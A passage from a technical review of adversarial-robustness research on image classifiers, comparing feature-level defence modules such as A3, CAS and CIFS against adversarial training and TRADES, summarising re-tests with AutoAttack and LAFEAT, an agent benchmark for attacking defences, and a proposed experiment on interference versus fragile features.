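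The diversity penalty, which trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, failed for a simpler reason. It has no obvious way of making gradients misleading, but the original evaluation stopped its attacks after ten steps. Using more and larger steps lowered accuracy from 48% to 10%, and repeated runs of a second kind of attack lowered it to zero. The original results already gave reason for doubt, because at a budget of 0.02 the ensemble appeared to beat an adversarially trained network, by 30.4% to 27.8%, without training on any attacks.

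The prototype conformity loss is closer to the feature-level defences because it restricts how a network arranges images in its hidden layers. A network trained with this loss had an accuracy of 0.28% under AutoAttack, which suggests that using internal activations as a training signal doesn't by itself produce robustness.

### Components that weakened adversarial training

Re-testing has repeatedly found that combining a new component with adversarial training is less robust than adversarial training alone, though designers often report that the combination is better than either part. In the most extreme case, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with *k*-winners-take-all kept 0.16% accuracy, while the same architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone.

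Two defences that act on the image also lost accuracy under stronger attacks. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros before the network receives it. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues measured 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its accuracy with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32% when Tramèr and colleagues used an attack that accounted for the randomness.

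These failures occur because a component that misleads the attack used for testing also misleads the one used for training. Adversarial training needs an attack that comes close to the worst allowed change, and without one the network trains on images that are too easy. It can then reach a low training loss without becoming robust, and may end up worse than if the designer had left the component out.

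Tramèr and colleagues took a version of ME-Net without adversarial training, removed the step that deletes and reconstructs pixels, and attacked the classifier alone. They couldn't lower its accuracy below 10%, while the complete defence kept about 15%. Most of this version's limited robustness therefore came from its weights, which had adapted to damaged images during training.

### Which kinds of adversarial training held up

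Croce and Hein concluded that the most robust defences were variants or fine-tuned versions of adversarial training. In their CIFAR-10 tests with a perturbation limit of 8/255, fifteen of the 24 later networks scored lower under AutoAttack than the network from Mądry and colleagues. The papers introducing seven of those fifteen had reported higher accuracy than the Mądry network's.

Some of the seven did train on attacked images, but made those images in an unusual way. Feature scattering, for example, maximises the distance between the features of clean and attacked images instead of the classification loss. Its accuracy fell from a reported 60.6% to 36.64% under stronger attacks. The network retains some robustness, but about seven points less than one trained with plain PGD. Cascade adversarial training, the other defence that held up in the study by Athalye and colleagues, had a reported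 accuracy of only 16% at half the usual budget, compared with over 70% for plain adversarial training.

Croce and Hein tested two networks from the paper that proposed the centre loss. The first had 93.52% clean accuracy, but its accuracy fell to zero under attack. The second had 80.89% clean accuracy and kept 43.48% under attack, below the 55.0% originally reported. Its lower clean accuracy is typical of adversarial training, which would also explain its remaining robustness. It still scored slightly below the network from Mądry and colleagues, so the centre loss brought no visible benefit.

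### Is the record biased against feature-level defences?

A supporter of feature-level methods could object that researchers designed the standard attacks around the loss at the network's output, and that few feature-level defences used strong training.

An attack that ignores how a defence's components work usually makes the defence look more robust than it is. *k*-winners-take-all kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 0.16% under an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for the method, though the two studies may have used different networks. CAS, the channel-suppression method, also looked robust until Yan and colleagues attacked its modules.

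However, attacks on the output alone could miss weaknesses inside loss-based defences. Yu, Gao and Xu tested this in *LAFEAT* by attacking intermediate layers as well as the output. They attached a small classifier to each intermediate block of a defended network and trained it while keeping the network fixed. The attack then used these classifiers' errors as extra guidance. An image counted as a success only if it fooled the original network.

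They tested 20 CIFAR-10 defences. The table gives a selection, with accuracy under the longest version of their attack in the last column.

| Defence | Claimed | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% | 59.37% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 62.14% | 53.74% | 53.64% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 35.94% |
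| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% | 35.14% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.09% |
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% |

Twelve of the 20 networks kept more than 43% accuracy, and the new attack lowered their accuracy by at most 0.22 points more than AutoAttack did. The other eight lost a further 0.25 to 2.33 points. Attacking intermediate features therefore helped mainly against networks that AutoAttack had already shown to be weak. This suggests that strong adversarial training doesn't leave large weaknesses in the hidden layers, since this attack probably would have exposed some of them.

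Yu and colleagues conclude instead that robustness depends on the hidden layers and that nobody should judge a network by its output alone. To support this, they trained two wide networks with seven-step PGD, and in one of them they also trained classifiers on the intermediate blocks to resist attack. Under their strongest test, the extra training raised robust accuracy only from 41.05% to 41.26%. Clean accuracy rose from 79.56% to 83.53%, which may be the more useful result.

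The complaint about training is more convincing. Two feature-level defences are far too few to dismiss the whole family, and both choose activations in a way that disrupts gradients. *k*-winners-take-all was adversarially trained, but discontinuities in its activation function made the training attacks ineffective, so nobody had given it strong adversarial training.

Changing the network's internal computation doesn't have to cause this problem. Hypersphere embedding changes what the deployed network computes by rescaling the features and weights of the last layer to a fixed length, though it treats all features alike and so isn't a feature-level defence. Together with adversarial training, it kept 53.64% accuracy, slightly more than TRADES. Later channel modules use smooth masks, which also let gradients pass, and train on attacked images, so they are a fairer test of the feature-level family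 than either of the two early methods.

### Re-testing by AI agents

Re-testing takes expert time, so most defences never get a careful adaptive attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI agents could do this work. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences of image classifiers and found 211 distinct ones with public code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of effort, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences whose code had been rewritten for a self-study course and was much easier to read.

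An agent succeeded if it lowered a defence's accuracy below half its clean accuracy. The best agent on the original code used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and succeeded on 11 of the 51 defences. On the course versions, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, succeeding on 18 of 24.

The agent's failures are weak evidence that the defences are robust, because many happened before the attack began. The best agent produced a usable version of the defended network in 31 of the 51 cases and a usable gradient in 22. A one-step attack then worked in 13 cases and a multi-step attack in 11. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. When a defence had misleading gradients, the agent never found the right remedy, a task that Tramèr and colleagues had said could not be automated.

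These results don't change the count for either family. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack in their benchmark doesn't definitively break a defence, since they may have run some defences in simplified form or with poor settings. Earlier attacks had already broken some of the defences. The collection also contains only a few versions of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the others, so the success rate doesn't measure how often each family fails.

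The 21% figure also comes from early-2025 models, and much more capable ones have appeared since. Cost was not the obstacle even then, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

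## Comparing the two approaches on the same networks

Each paper uses its own networks and training schedule, so attacking published defences one at a time can't show whether a new loss or a new component adds more robustness. Gonçalves and colleagues kept both fixed when they tested their module, A3. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and the wider WRN-34-10, with plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART. They then combined each loss with A3 and with seven earlier plug-in methods. All training used ten-step PGD at 8/255.

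### Three losses and eight modules

The comparison includes CAS, CIFS, FSR, RiFT and three other methods. FPCM adjusts high- and low-frequency features separately, EMFF estimates the uncertainty of features in several layers, and FTA2C extends FSR's repair stage. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Module | ResNet-18, plain | ResNet-18, TRADES | ResNet-18, MART | Wide, plain | Wide, TRADES | Wide, MART |
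|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.28% | 46.98% | 45.88% | 48.18% | 49.33% | 48.51% |
| CAS | 43.40% | 45.12% | 43.75% | 46.62% | 47.61% | 47.27% |
| CIFS | 43.65% | 45.39% | 44.06% | 46.59% | 47.96% | 47.16% |
| FSR | 45.92% | 47.50% | 46.16% | 48.80% | 50.08% | 49.15% |
| FPCM | 46.14% | 48.67% | 43.46% | 47.36% | 48.54% | 49.36% |
| RiFT | 46.21% | 48.24% | 46.31% | 48.74% | 49.64% | 49.64% |
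| EMFF | 45.84% | 47.13% | 45.61% | 49.10% | 49.66% | 49.94% |
| FTA2C | 45.42% | 48.68% | 45.69% | 48.10% | 50.17% | 49.18% |
| A3 | 47.28% | 49.27% | 47.29% | 51.62% | 51.41% | 50.59% |

On ResNet-18, replacing plain adversarial training with TRADES adds 2.7 points. Only one module, A3, adds more to plain adversarial training, with a gain of 3.0 points. The same is true on the wide network, where TRADES adds 1.2 points and A3 adds 3.4.

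Only some modules have a consistent effect. CAS and CIFS lower accuracy in all six settings, by an average of 1.6 and 1.4 points, while FSR and A3 raise it in all six, by an average of 0.7 and 2.4 points. RiFT also seems to help in every setting, but its last entry, with MART on the wide network, is doubtful. Those results exactly match the TRADES results on CIFAR-10 and the plain results on CIFAR-100, which looks like a copying error. The other three modules help in some settings and hurt in others. FPCM's effect ranges from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 2.4.

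The gains from TRADES and A3 partly overlap. On ResNet-18, their separate gains add up to 5.7 points, but combining them gains 5.0. On the wide network, A3 does slightly better with plain adversarial training than with TRADES.

Gonçalves and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, bringing the total to 18 settings. A3 raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all 18 and FSR in only 14, while CAS and CIFS lowered it in all 18. TRADES lost its advantage on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With ResNet-18 it scored 14.80% there, compared with 16.42% for plain adversarial training, so changing the loss doesn't always help either.

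### Natural and boundary error

Separating natural error from boundary error shows where these gains and losses come from. For plain adversarial training on ResNet-18, natural error is 100 − 85.04, or 14.96%, and boundary error is 85.04 − 44.28, or 40.76%. The last column of the table gives boundary error divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies under attack.

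| ResNet-18 | Natural error | Boundary error | Total | Correct images lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 14.96% | 40.76% | 55.72% | 47.9% |
| TRADES | 15.98% | 37.04% | 53.02% | 44.1% |
| Plain with CAS | 17.55% | 39.05% | 56.60% | 47.4% |
| Plain with CIFS | 19.38% | 36.97% | 56.35% | 45.9% |
| Plain with FSR | 17.22% | 36.86% | 54.08% | 44.5% |
| Plain with A3 | 15.63% | 37.09% | 52.72% | 44.0% |

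TRADES misclassifies one more clean image per hundred but loses 3.7 fewer to the attack. CIFS reduces boundary error by about as much, but does worse overall than plain training because its natural error rises by 4.4 points. The last column matters because boundary error falls automatically when a network gets more clean images wrong, since the attacker then has fewer correct answers to change. Judged by that column, CIFS still makes answers slightly more stable, and CAS barely does.

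A3 with plain adversarial training has almost the same split between natural and boundary error as TRADES. This may be because A3's contrastive loss, like TRADES, makes the outputs for clean and attacked images more similar. Adding A3 to plain adversarial training therefore changes the loss as well as the architecture. Adding it to TRADES is a better test of the module, since TRADES already compares the two outputs. When added to TRADES, A3 lowers boundary error by another 2.5 points and raises natural error by 0.3.

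### Switching the module off

Gonçalves and colleagues also tested one trained ResNet-18 with A3 in different modes, without changing the other weights. The C&W column shows results for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which is designed to raise a wrong class's score above the correct one's, whereas FGSM and PGD maximise cross-entropy.

| | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
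|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without A3 | 85.04% | 56.96% | 49.12% | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, switched off | 85.11% | 57.78% | 51.56% | 48.87% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, amplifying | 84.16% | 56.20% | 50.38% | 47.81% | 50.69% | 45.92% |
| Trained with A3, attenuating | 84.37% | 62.43% | 58.66% | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

Most of A3's gain under AutoAttack comes from the weights learned in training. Training with A3 adds 3.00 points over plain training, and 2.44 of those points remain when the module is switched off, so the active module accounts for 0.56. Even the amplifying mode, which is trained to worsen predictions, beats the network trained without A3 by 1.6 points.

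Under 20-step PGD, the weights again contribute 2.44 points, but the active module adds 7.10. Someone who tested only with PGD would conclude that the module provides three-quarters of the robustness gain, but under AutoAttack its share is less than a fifth.

Clean accuracy rises slightly when the module is off, so there is no obvious sign that the final layer depends on attenuated activations. Only an averaging step and a linear layer come after A3 in this network, so checking this by retraining the linear layer would take little compute.

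The test doesn't show what improved the weights. The module may have helped by changing the activations during training, or most of the improvement may have come from the two extra losses. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.70% without the contrastive loss and 45.41% without the ranking loss. A network trained with the module and neither loss would distinguish these explanations, but Gonçalves and colleagues don't report one.

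Another of their tests suggests that the ranking loss is less important than it looked. They replaced it with the attenuated network's cross-entropy on attacked images, a term that plain adversarial training already contains. Accuracy was 46.73%, so counting an existing term twice recovered 1.3 of the 1.9 points lost by removing the ranking loss. Either the balance between the terms matters a great deal, or results vary by about this much from run to run.

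### Why PGD and AutoAttack disagree

The active A3 module helps mainly against attacks on cross-entropy. It adds 8.1 points under 100-step PGD but only 0.7 under C&W. 100-step PGD is slightly stronger than C&W against the network trained without A3, but 4.7 points weaker against the network with A3 active.

Some difference between attacks is normal. In Croce and Hein's tests of six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.9 points higher under their improved PGD with cross-entropy than under its targeted version with their alternative loss. But A3's accuracy falls by 11.4 points between 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, compared with 4.8 points both for plain adversarial training and for A3 with the module switched off.

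Lower confidence could explain this. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers under 100-step PGD was 63.8% without A3 and 43.8% with it. Cross-entropy is a poor objective for an attack when several wrong classes share the probability, as Robey and colleagues argued about ordinary adversarial training. An attacker could test the explanation by multiplying the class scores by a constant before computing the loss, or by running a long PGD attack that maximises the margin of a single wrong class over the correct one.

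The choice of scaling formula also matters much less under AutoAttack, the stronger test, than under 20-step PGD. Gonçalves and colleagues tried eight versions, and accuracy ranged from 51.50% to 58.66% under PGD but only from 46.13% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. Replacing the soft mask with a hard one lowered accuracy by 6.4 points under PGD and by less than half a point under AutoAttack.

Gonçalves and colleagues checked for gradient masking in three ways. Accuracy fell as they increased PGD from 1 to 200 steps and as they raised the budget from 2/255 to 64/255, and Square Attack was weaker than the three gradient-based attacks. These results make severe masking unlikely. But a network on which cross-entropy is a poor but usable guide for attacks would also pass all three checks, because more steps and larger budgets would still help the attack. The attacks also did not specifically target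 A3's mask.

### Why one comparison can't settle the question

A3's designers ran the comparison. They tuned A3 on ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training, but used the other modules with the settings those modules' designers recommended. The active module adds 0.56 percentage points, a net difference of 56 images in a test set of 10,000. They report no repeated runs, so we don't know how much this difference would vary if the networks were trained again.

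Results from placing the module at different positions also suggest that training with A3 can be unpredictable. On ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.02% with the module after the first block, 44.75% after the third and 47.28% after the fourth. With modules after both the third and fourth blocks, it fell to 36.87%, more than seven percentage points below the network with no module.

The closest thing to independent evidence comes from researchers testing each other's modules, and their results conflict. Yan and colleagues, who designed CIFS, tested it with two of the attacks in AutoAttack on 2,000 images. ResNet-18 scored 44.00% without a module, 42.70% with CAS and 46.20% with CIFS. CIFS gained 2.2 points in its designers' test but lost 0.6 in Gonçalves and colleagues' comparison. Yan and colleagues used fewer attacks and tested networks at the end of training, when CIFS benefits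 from reducing robust overfitting. Both teams found that CAS lowers accuracy, which makes that result more credible, although both were promoting a competing module.

A3 uses extra computation more efficiently than a wider network does. Replacing ResNet-18 with the wide network takes about twelve times the computation per image and adds 3.9 points under plain adversarial training, while A3 adds 3.0 points with 0.4% more computation. Extra parameters alone don't seem to explain this gain, since FTA2C nearly doubles the size of ResNet-18 and adds only 1.1 points.

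However, this compares computation at deployment, not during training. A3's losses require clean images as well as attacked ones. Ten-step training already takes eleven gradient computations per batch, so one extra pass on clean images would add about 9%. A compute-matched test would give plain adversarial training the same total computation through longer training or more attack steps.

### Attacks of a kind not used in training

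The A3 comparison measures accuracy under attack only in the ℓ∞ norm. Gonçalves and colleagues varied the attack budget, and A3's advantage under 20-step PGD was largest around 16/255, twice the training budget. But PGD exaggerates the active module's contribution, and increasing the ℓ∞ budget does not test other kinds of attack.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* provides broader evidence about losses. TRADES kept its overall lead when the tests included kinds of change not used in training. The researchers tuned each configuration separately and used the same ten-step training attack for both losses, so neither benefited from a stronger attack. The best configuration, a large convolutional network trained with TRADES, averaged 66% over six datasets and five kinds of test. On two datasets, the best configurations stayed above 80% in every test.

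Networks that did well in one kind of test also tended to do well in the others. The average rank correlation between tests was about 0.8 for both losses. This doesn't necessarily mean that robustness to ℓ∞ attacks carries over to other changes, because the networks differed in size, architecture and pretraining, and a better starting network would do better in every test. The benchmark didn't include plug-in modules, so it can't show whether a module's gain would carry over.

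### Where the explanations predict different results

If fragility comes from the data, a network that relies on a faint predictive pattern will be fragile however it stores that pattern, whereas if fragility comes from interference, the arrangement of the features matters more. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust when its direction is at right angles to the directions that affect the decision, and fragile when it overlaps with them. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it alone accounted for fragility.

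| What predicts the label | Feature directions at right angles | Overlapping feature directions |
|---|---|---|
| Only sturdy patterns | Both: robust | Data: robust. Interference: fragile |
| Sturdy and faint patterns | Data: fragile. Interference: robust | Both: fragile |

Neither explanation can fully account for fragility in every network, because overlap alone made Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic networks fragile, and giving a pattern its own dimension doesn't protect it if the attacker can reverse it. How much each contributes on photographs is unknown.

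A more practical test would be to reduce interference without training on attacked images. This should make the network substantially more robust if interference is the main cause of its vulnerability. If fragile patterns are the main cause, the network should stay fragile until it is trained with a loss or data that discourages their use. The result from the vision transformers with narrow layers counts against interference, but their clean accuracy also changed by more than 30 points. Stevinson and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks would make a better test, because their overlap fell from 0.60 to 0.12 while clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%, but the researchers don't report those networks' accuracy under attack.

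The explanations also differ on what a network loses by becoming robust. Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, robustness means giving up the extra capacity that superposition provides. A wide enough network should then recover the lost clean accuracy. If the accuracy is instead lost because the network ignores fragile but predictive patterns, a wider network can recover it only by using those patterns again.

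Their predictions for new threat models also differ. Whether a pattern is fragile depends on what the attacker may change. For example, two linear features of a CIFAR-10 image could both have weight vectors of length 1, with one spreading its weight evenly over all 3,072 values and the other over only 12. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move the spread-out feature by 1.74 and the concentrated one by 0.11. An ℓ1 attacker, whose absolute changes can sum to at most 12, can move the spread-out feature by 0.22 and the concentrated one by 3.46. Training against the ℓ∞ attacker favours the concentrated feature, which is easier for the ℓ1 attacker to change. The data explanation therefore gives no reason to expect robustness gains to carry over to a new threat model, and in this example they would reverse.

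Reducing interference between features should improve robustness to a broader range of attacks, because activating one feature then disturbs the others less, whatever kind of change activated it. If a defence reduced overlap but helped only against the attack used in training, that would be evidence against the interference explanation.

### An experiment that could decide

We don't know all the features in a photograph, so a decisive experiment would start by adding known ones. Researchers could give CIFAR-10 photographs random labels, so that nothing in the original image predicts the label, and then add patterns that match the label on 90% of images. Strong patterns would change pixel values by 32/255 and faint ones by 2/255. An attacker who can change pixel values by up to 8/255 could reverse the faint patterns but not the strong ones. One version of the dataset would contain only strong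 patterns, and the other would contain both kinds.

The networks would have more channels than patterns, so they could store the patterns either at right angles or with overlap. The researchers could estimate each pattern's direction by adding the pattern to clean images and measuring how the activations change. A penalty would reduce the overlap in half of the networks and increase it in the other half, without changing the layer's width or using attacked images. This design would fill all four cells of the table above.

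They would train half of the networks in each cell on clean images and half with TRADES. Each of these would come in four versions:

- no module
- A3 in training only, with the main loss acting on unscaled activations and the module used only to compute the two extra losses
- A3 in training and at deployment
- A3 with a fixed random mask in place of the learned one.

The second version removes a difficulty with A3, whose ranking loss cannot be computed without a module. The deployed network keeps any benefit of that loss, and its operations stay the same. For the third version, the researchers would also switch off the module, retrain the final layer and run the attacks again.

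Every version should get the same number of gradient computations and the same number of tuning trials. The researchers should choose settings and stopping points on separate validation images. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, six runs of each version would give about an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference.

People who didn't design the defence should attack it with full access to the network. Besides AutoAttack, they should use many-step attacks that raise one wrong class's score relative to the correct class's, attacks aimed at the mask, and adversarial images generated with the module turned off. An image would count as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. Separate tests would use ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and ordinary corruptions.

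If lowering the overlap makes networks trained on clean images robust when the patterns are sturdy, interference is a cause that a defender can treat directly. If those networks stay fragile when the data also contain faint patterns, the defender still has to deal with the patterns. For the module, the important comparison is between using A3 only in training and keeping it at deployment. If keeping it works clearly better, that would be evidence that the feature-level operation itself provides robustness. If the random mask did equally well, the choice of channels would not be the reason.

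Planted patterns are simpler than natural features, so the researchers should repeat the comparison of losses and modules on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They couldn't control the features in those images, but they could check whether the module still contributes as little as it did in the A3 study.
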